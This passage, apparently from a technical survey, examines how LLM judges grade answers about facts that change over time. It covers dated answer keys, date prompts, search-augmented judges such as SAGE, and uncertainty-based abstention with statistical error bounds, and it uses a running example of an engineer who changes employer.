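The pipeline could treat an old fact as new knowledge if it was only recently added to Wikidata, such as an engineer's 2009 degree that an editor added in July 2025. The database query also confirms only that Wikidata has a single answer, not that the answer is true. Each batch of questions starts to go out of date once it is finished. Replacing it with new questions keeps the test current but makes it hard to tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or the questions.

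*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) updates the answers to a fixed set of questions about finance. Each question comes with a small program that fetches its answer from a professional data service. The programs run daily without a language model, and over three days 70% of the answers changed. Each day's key is saved permanently, and every evaluation must cite the date of the key it used. If an answer is missing, the evaluation fails instead of using an old value. This largely reconciles reproducibility with correctness, because anyone can regrade with the key for a given day. But the method needs a reliable source that a program can query, and no such source records where ordinary engineers work.

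### Keys that list past values

The third design keeps the old answers with their dates. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) introduced it in *DyKnow* to test what models know. For each fact, they retrieved the current value from Wikidata, along with every earlier value and the period when it was true. An answer is correct if it matches the current value, outdated if it matches an earlier one, and irrelevant if it matches none. At the time of the study, the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo played for Al-Nassr, so "Juventus" was outdated and "Lakers" was irrelevant.

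One audit tested 24 models on 130 facts about countries, athletes and organisations. GPT-4 had the best result, with 80% correct, 13% outdated and 7% irrelevant. The breakdown is more informative for weaker models. Bloom and OLMo 7B would have scored the same on an ordinary answer key, because both were correct on 35% of the facts, but 49% of Bloom's answers were outdated, compared with 36% of OLMo's.

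An entry for the engineer might look like this:

```
Question:  Which company does the engineer work for?

A    June 2020 to August 2026     old staff page
B    September 2026 to present    company announcement
```

A judge with this entry can grade "She works at A" as outdated and "She works at C" as wrong without any other knowledge of her. The same entry works for a question about 2023, for which A is the correct answer. Elbadry and colleagues use full histories like this to separate two kinds of outdated answer. A model that gives the value that was true at its training cutoff needs newer data, but one that gives an even older value may already have had the newer one in its training data.

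Dated keys can also fail to detect outdated information. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on stated dates. Claude Opus 5.5 was correct on 46.7% of 880 questions, and only 6.5% of its answers were outdated. Most of the other answers matched no value in the recorded history. But in 234 of the questions, an earlier value was the same as the correct one, so a model with outdated information could pass. The same would happen with the engineer if she left A for B and later returned to A.

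A longer history also gives a wrong answer more chances to match an old value. In a second run, outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for values that took effect after a model's cutoff. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent different value as outdated, the difference shrank to 3.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Comparisons between groups of facts should therefore account for the number of past values on each list.

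Nicolaysen's scoring program doesn't use an LLM judge, so a judge's memory can't affect the grades. However, the program found no usable value in 94% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) includes the outdated guideline's answer as one of the options, so a model's choice shows whether it is following old advice.

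Someone still has to notice when a fact changes. For each answer, *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, stores the source's web address, the access date, the supporting sentence and the date the rule took effect. If a rule changes, the test's maintainers can find the affected entries and compare the stored sentence with the new text. Mousavi and colleagues could rely on Wikidata's editors to notice changes because the study's facts were about large countries, famous athletes and major organisations. For a little-known engineer, the evaluator would probably have to write the history by hand and recheck it before each use.

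## Judges that search or decline to judge

Most engineers don't have a dated answer key, but they can still give the judge today's date, let it search the web, or let it abstain when its confidence is low.

### Telling the judge the date

Adding the date takes one line:

```
Today's date is 5 December 2026. Grade the answer as of this date.
```

The date identifies the moment the question is about, but not what has happened since the judge's training data ended. In the earlier pair of worlds, the date is the same whether or not the engineer has moved, so it can't help a judge tell them apart. At most, the date could lower the judge's confidence. A judge that allowed for 18 months of missing news would put the chance that someone had changed employer at around 30%, and could then abstain or ask for a search. It might also be less likely to dismiss a recent event as invented.

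No published experiment seems to have compared the same judge with and without today's date. Shah and colleagues' test on replaced internet standards comes closest, but every question included a date, so there was no undated version for comparison. Their four main judges accepted nearly all the correct answers about earlier dates, so they could apply a date when the prompt also contained dated documents. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) includes a more explicit checking prompt, with instructions for the judging model to decide "AS OF" a stated year and to interpret relative dates from that year.

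Results from models that answer questions aren't encouraging. When Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date of the question in their 50 cases of reversed advice, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in 6 cases and the larger Llama model in 7, far fewer than when the prompt also said when the old advice had expired. In a separate test, they gave models a medical recommendation with its date and the date of the question, and asked whether it was current, superseded or uncertain. A Llama model called every outdated recommendation superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones, so a verdict of "superseded" from that model would be weak evidence that the advice had changed.

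Including a date in the prompt can also change a model's answers to questions that don't depend on the date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six open models on four benchmarks of such questions, including maths and coding. Switching between two plausible dates changed whether the model was right on a median of 6.6% of items, and moving the date by one day did so on 4.3%. Overall scores usually moved by only about 2 points, because most gains and losses cancelled out. The researchers report that the date also changed LLM judges' verdicts.

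Many open models' prompt templates insert today's date, and none of the eleven evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues checked holds that date constant by default. A judge's prompt may therefore already contain a date that changes between runs. An evaluator who adds a "Current date" line, as *Dating the Model* (2026) does in its prompts, should choose the date deliberately and record it with the results.

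### Judges that always search

Unlike a date, a search can tell the judge about the move itself. SAFE, from 2024, was an early judge of this kind. It used a language model to split a long answer into separate facts and check each one with a Google search. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, built a judge for short answers that searches three times and uses what it has found to improve the next query. It works like this:

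1. The judge writes a query from the question, without assuming that the answer is right.
2. It summarises the top three search results.
3. It notes whether the summary supports or contradicts the answer, and what is still missing.
4. It writes a better query from those notes and repeats the process, for three rounds in all.
5. It reads everything it has collected and marks the answer true or false.

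In one example, the question was when a pitcher last threw a perfect game in baseball, and the answer named a game from August 2012. The first search found one from June 2023. The judge then searched for games after 2012 and rejected the answer as outdated.

To test the method, Badshah and colleagues had three graduate researchers grade 300 answers per model on each of two question sets, AmbigQA and HotpotQA. The table shows Cohen's kappa between their majority verdict and several reference-free judging methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also judged them, except in the third row, where two other models joined it.

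| Method | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Majority of ten attempts from memory | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Majority of three models, from memory | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One search, raw results | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| One search, with summary and notes | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search helped more than polling several models, which fits the earlier point that models often share mistakes. Switching to a different search engine lowered the kappa for three rounds on AmbigQA from 0.91 to 0.70. These are old models, and newer ones would probably do better from memory, but a model's memory cannot include events after its training cutoff.

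The human graders could see each dataset's reference answer and treated it as the main standard. The kappas therefore show how well the judge reproduces an answer key, as in the FreshEval study.

This matters most for FreshQA, the only set in the study designed around changing facts. Badshah and colleagues had no human grades for it, so they compared the judge's verdicts with those of GPT-4, which had the reference answers. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers from memory, it accepted 81%, while GPT-4 accepted 45%. With search, GPT-4o-mini accepted 57%, and its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 59% to 78%.

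Some of the remaining disagreement may come from an outdated answer key. The FreshQA version was from December 18, 2024, but the searches ran in 2025. One question is where EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference, is being held this year. The judge correctly found Suzhou, the 2025 location. A key from December 2024 would presumably list Miami, so the comparison would count a correct verdict as an error.

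The method has other weaknesses when facts change. Each search result consists of a title, a snippet and a web address, so the judge learns a page's date only if one of these includes it. The method also doesn't give more weight to reliable sources, and Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can't discount an outdated claim if several sources agree on it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the final prompt allows the judge to accept an answer that its own memory supports.

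Badshah and colleagues read 100 cases in which the judge disagreed with the human majority. In 32%, the evidence was accurate but the judge reasoned badly from it. In 15%, the search found too little, especially about recent events with limited coverage, and in 13%, the judge relied on memory instead and invented a justification. Conflicting evidence caused 7% of the disagreements.

Each answer takes ten model calls and three searches. That costs less than half a cent with GPT-4o-mini and takes about 26 seconds, compared with under 2 seconds for a judge that does not search.

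Giving a judge the relevant source may improve its accuracy more than paying for a stronger judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a paper from the company Hosho, compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On one benchmark of claims to check against a source, the judges' balanced accuracy (where 0.5 is chance) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The researchers supplied the source themselves, so the results show the value of the right evidence but not how often a search would find it.

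### Searching only when unsure

Searching for every answer wastes time on facts the judge can check without it. One alternative is to let the judge choose when to search. D'Angelo's *Real-Time Fact Checking for LLM Outputs* describes a grader that does this in Promptfoo, a commercial evaluation tool. Its prompt instructs it to search when the rubric mentions things like current prices, the latest software versions, or news. D'Angelo estimates that searching adds 2 to 5 seconds per check. Because the decision depends on the rubric's wording, "names her employer" might not trigger a search even where "names her current employer" would.

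Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, base the decision on the judge's uncertainty instead. The judge first grades the answer from memory, and the method reads off the probability p that it gives to the verdict "True". The uncertainty score is the entropy of that probability:

U = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. A judge scores 0.06 whether it puts 99% on "True" or 99% on "False". The score therefore measures how divided the judge is between the two verdicts and does not directly indicate which one is right.

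Two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, then determine what happens:

- If the uncertainty from memory is at most t₁, the judge's verdict stands and there is no search.
- Otherwise the method searches the web with the original question, adds the top three results to the prompt, and has the judge grade the answer again. If the new uncertainty is at most t₂, this verdict stands.
- If the uncertainty is still too high, the judge abstains.

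The next table applies the rule to the true statement "She works at B". The probabilities are invented. The thresholds are 0.10 for memory and 0.20 after a search.

| Judge's memory | p from memory (U) | What the search finds | p after search (U) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm belief in A | 0.01 (0.06) | No search | None | Rejects, wrongly |
| Weak belief in A | 0.30 (0.61) | B's announcement | 0.98 (0.10) | Accepts, correctly |
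| Weak belief in A | 0.30 (0.61) | Old staff page at A | 0.03 (0.13) | Rejects, wrongly |
| No belief | 0.50 (0.69) | Nothing useful | 0.60 (0.67) | Abstains |

### Setting the error limit

The thresholds come from a calibration set, a sample of answers for which the evaluator already knows the right verdict. The evaluator also picks a limit on the share of accepted verdicts that may be wrong. For any pair of thresholds, the evaluator can count how many verdicts in the sample the rule would accept and how many of those are wrong. The error rate in the sample may be lower than the true rate by chance, so the method doesn't assume the two are equal.

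It uses the 1934 Clopper-Pearson bound. The one-sided 95% version gives the highest true error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. With 5 errors in 100 accepted verdicts, the observed rate is 5% but the bound is about 10%, so an evaluator with a limit of 8% would have to reject those thresholds. With 50 errors in 1,000, the observed rate is the same but the bound is about 6.3%. Badshah and colleagues prove that the bound still holds when some verdicts come from memory and others from a search, as long as the two thresholds are fixed in advance.

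In practice, the method chooses its thresholds by trying every pair and keeping the one that accepts the most verdicts while its bound stays under the limit. With 1,000 calibration answers there can be up to a million pairs, and some will pass by luck. The strict correction divides the 5% risk by the number of pairs, which makes each pair much harder to approve. Badshah and colleagues report their main results without this correction and give the corrected figures in an appendix.

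### How much the judge could grade

The experiments used two answering models, four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. In each of 100 random splits, half the questions were used to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The table shows coverage, the share of answers on which the judge gave a verdict instead of abstaining. The judge here is Qwen3-8B, grading its own answers with a 20% error limit.

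| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage from memory only | 59% | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| Coverage with search | 100% | 82% | 100% | 74% |
| Coverage with search, corrected for trying many thresholds | 93% | 5% | 100% | 30% |
| Items on which search raised uncertainty | 20% | 28% | 14% | 29% |

Search raised uncorrected coverage on NQ-Open from 7% to 82%, but the corrected figure with search is 5%. Because the 7% is uncorrected, the last two coverage rows don't show that search made things worse. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is far too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers, and that an evaluator could justify coverage much closer to 82%. The observed error rates support them, since the average on the test halves stayed at or below the limit in every setting. Still, anyone who wants the formal guarantee has to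 accept the corrected figure or choose the thresholds on separate data.

A 20% limit is also loose, since it allows one in five accepted verdicts to be wrong. With a 5% limit, this judge's coverage fell to 12% on TriviaQA and to zero on the other three datasets, even with search and without the correction.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the search results. As a control, Badshah and colleagues ran the search prompt with the space for results left empty. On HotpotQA, this raised coverage from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% with results. On TriviaQA, coverage was 59% from memory, 83% with the empty search prompt and 100% with results. The paper says that the versions without search reached at most 7% on HotpotQA, but that leaves out this control. The new prompt may have made the judge less willing to accept unsupported answers, which would help a judge that accepts too many.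 NQ-Open had no such control, so much of the rise there from 7% to 82% might also have come from the prompt.

Search did improve the verdicts themselves. Before any thresholds, Qwen3-8B was right on 54% of NQ-Open answers from memory and 79% after a search, and on PopQA it went from 44% to 88%. (The standard for "right" was a smaller model's comparison with the dataset's reference answer, so some of the counted errors may be mistakes in the labels.)

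### Confident in an old value

The first row of the engineer table is the main problem for changing facts. A judge that is confident the engineer works at A never searches, so it never reads the announcement that would correct it. An entropy check would catch this error only if judges were less confident about facts that had changed, and the tests by Elbadry and colleagues give little reason to expect that.

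How often a judge fails to search for a changed fact depends on how many verdicts it gives from memory. On TriviaQA with a 20% limit, a 14-billion-parameter judge graded about 45% of the answers without searching. If its confidence were unrelated to whether a fact had changed, it would also skip the search for about 45% of the changed facts. The weakest judge graded only 9% of the answers without searching, so a better-informed judge can be at greater risk of missing a change.

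Good confidence calibration wouldn't fix this. Suppose 5% of the facts in a test have changed, and a judge is right about every unchanged fact and wrong about every changed one. If it is 95% sure of every verdict, its calibration is perfect, because it is right 95% of the time. But no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its correct verdicts.

An error limit has the same weakness, because it applies to the average error rate over all accepted verdicts. In the earlier example with 5% of items changed, the judge was wrong on 4.5% of its verdicts, which would satisfy a limit of 10%, but it still ranked Stale above Fresh.

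The guarantee also assumes that new items resemble the calibration items. Badshah and colleagues say that a different task, answering model or judge requires new calibration, but the assumption can also fail over time even if the judge and questions stay the same. In the earlier constant-rate example, the share of current answers that the judge wrongly rejects rises from 12% to 31% within a year. Thresholds that met a 20% limit at the start of that year could therefore far exceed it by the end.

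To test one effect of time, Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches for the same TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions about three months later. The old and new sets of pages overlapped by an average of only 47% on TriviaQA and 40% on HotpotQA. With the original thresholds, error rates stayed under the limit and coverage moved by at most 6 points. This is good evidence that the method can tolerate changes in search results. But the questions, reference labels and verdicts from memory were unchanged, so the test doesn't show how the method handles facts whose true values change. According to *When Benchmarks Age*, only about 2% of TriviaQA's questions are about time-varying facts.

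An evaluator could avoid the skipped searches by always searching when a question is about a fact that changes over time, as *PeopleSearchBench* does for every criterion, and using confidence to decide only for the other questions. Sorting the questions looks feasible, since a language model did it fairly well for *When Benchmarks Age*. Nobody seems to have tested a judge built this way.

Another option is to improve the uncertainty score. Badshah and colleagues also trained a small add-on to the judge to predict whether its verdict was correct. With a 10% limit, this raised coverage on HotpotQA from 4% to 44%. Elbadry and colleagues found that a model's internal activations contain some information about change, so a score trained on recently changed facts might flag them for a search. This would need access to the model's internals, which evaluators don't have for most commercial judges.

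Either way, the calibration set needs enough changed facts, with current labels, for the evaluator to check the judge's error rate on them separately. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on these facts, the evaluator needs 14 accepted verdicts to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 20%, and 59 to show that it is at most 5%.

Abstention can rank the worse system first if nobody grades the answers the judge leaves out. Suppose a judge recognised every changed fact and abstained on exactly those items. In the earlier example with 30% of items changed, only the unchanged items would remain. Fresh is right on 90% of those and Stale on 95%, so Stale would come first despite being the worse system overall, even if every verdict were correct. Badshah and colleagues intend the abstained items for human review, which would make abstention useful for changing facts, but their experiments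 exclude those items.

### When the search finds the wrong page

A search can also return an outdated page, as in the third row of the engineer table. The best measurements of this come from studies of models that answer questions. These studies did not test judges, which are given a candidate answer and may react differently.

In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and built a search engine containing both old and new versions of each article. With ordinary ranking, the top five results included an outdated page for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Ranking newer pages higher reduced the share of questions with an outdated page to 50%, but also reduced the share with a current one to 70%.

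They then gave three models one current passage and one other passage. They included today's date and each passage's date in the prompt, and told the model to prefer the most recent information. The table shows how often the answer was fully correct.

| Second passage and order | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar topic, no answer in it | 93% | 90% | 80% |
| Outdated, most relevant first | 83% | 68% | 56% |
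| Outdated, newest first | 90% | 71% | 42% |
| Outdated, oldest first | 75% | 64% | 70% |

Outdated passages did far more damage than merely unhelpful ones, even when the prompt included every date. Putting the newest passage first helped the larger Llama model and hurt Qwen, so an evaluator can't rely on one order for every model. These models are a couple of years old, and current ones may handle dates better. The outdated passages were earlier versions of the same article, so they looked more like the current ones than most old web pages would.

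When the search returned only outdated pages, the models often gave confident wrong answers. When it returned neither a current nor an outdated page, they abstained more often. If judges behave the same way, an outdated page is worse for the abstention rule than an empty result, because it can lower the judge's uncertainty below the second threshold and lead it to give a wrong verdict instead of abstaining.

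Ahmed and colleagues tested models on advice that had since been reversed and found that they mostly adopted the answer in the document they were given, much as judges deferred to incomplete records of replaced standards. Across four open models and four subjects, one outdated document overturned 17% to 91% of previously correct answers when the prompt included an instruction to follow it. Software questions were the least affected. In the medical tests, current documents corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that the models had got wrong without a document. Ranking documents partly by date reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document.

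Dates on web pages often mislead because they show when a page changed, not when a fact did. Suppose company A redesigned its website in October 2026 and left the engineer on its staff page. That page would look newer than B's September announcement, and a judge that trusted the latest date would conclude that she works at A.

Kumar and colleagues tested judges with wrong evidence, but not with outdated evidence. When they replaced the true source with a plausible but wrong document of the same length, the judges' false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Hiding the true source among ten irrelevant documents did much less harm, reducing the share of real errors the judges found by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

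Searches are least reliable for people with little online presence. If a search for the engineer finds nothing, the judge should abstain, although the SAGE prompt would let it fall back on memory. If the search finds someone else with the same name, the judge may grade the answer against the wrong person's career. And if the only page about her is the old one from A, the search reinforces the judge's outdated information. The judge then becomes less uncertain and rejects "She works at B", and the answer never reaches a person who could check it.
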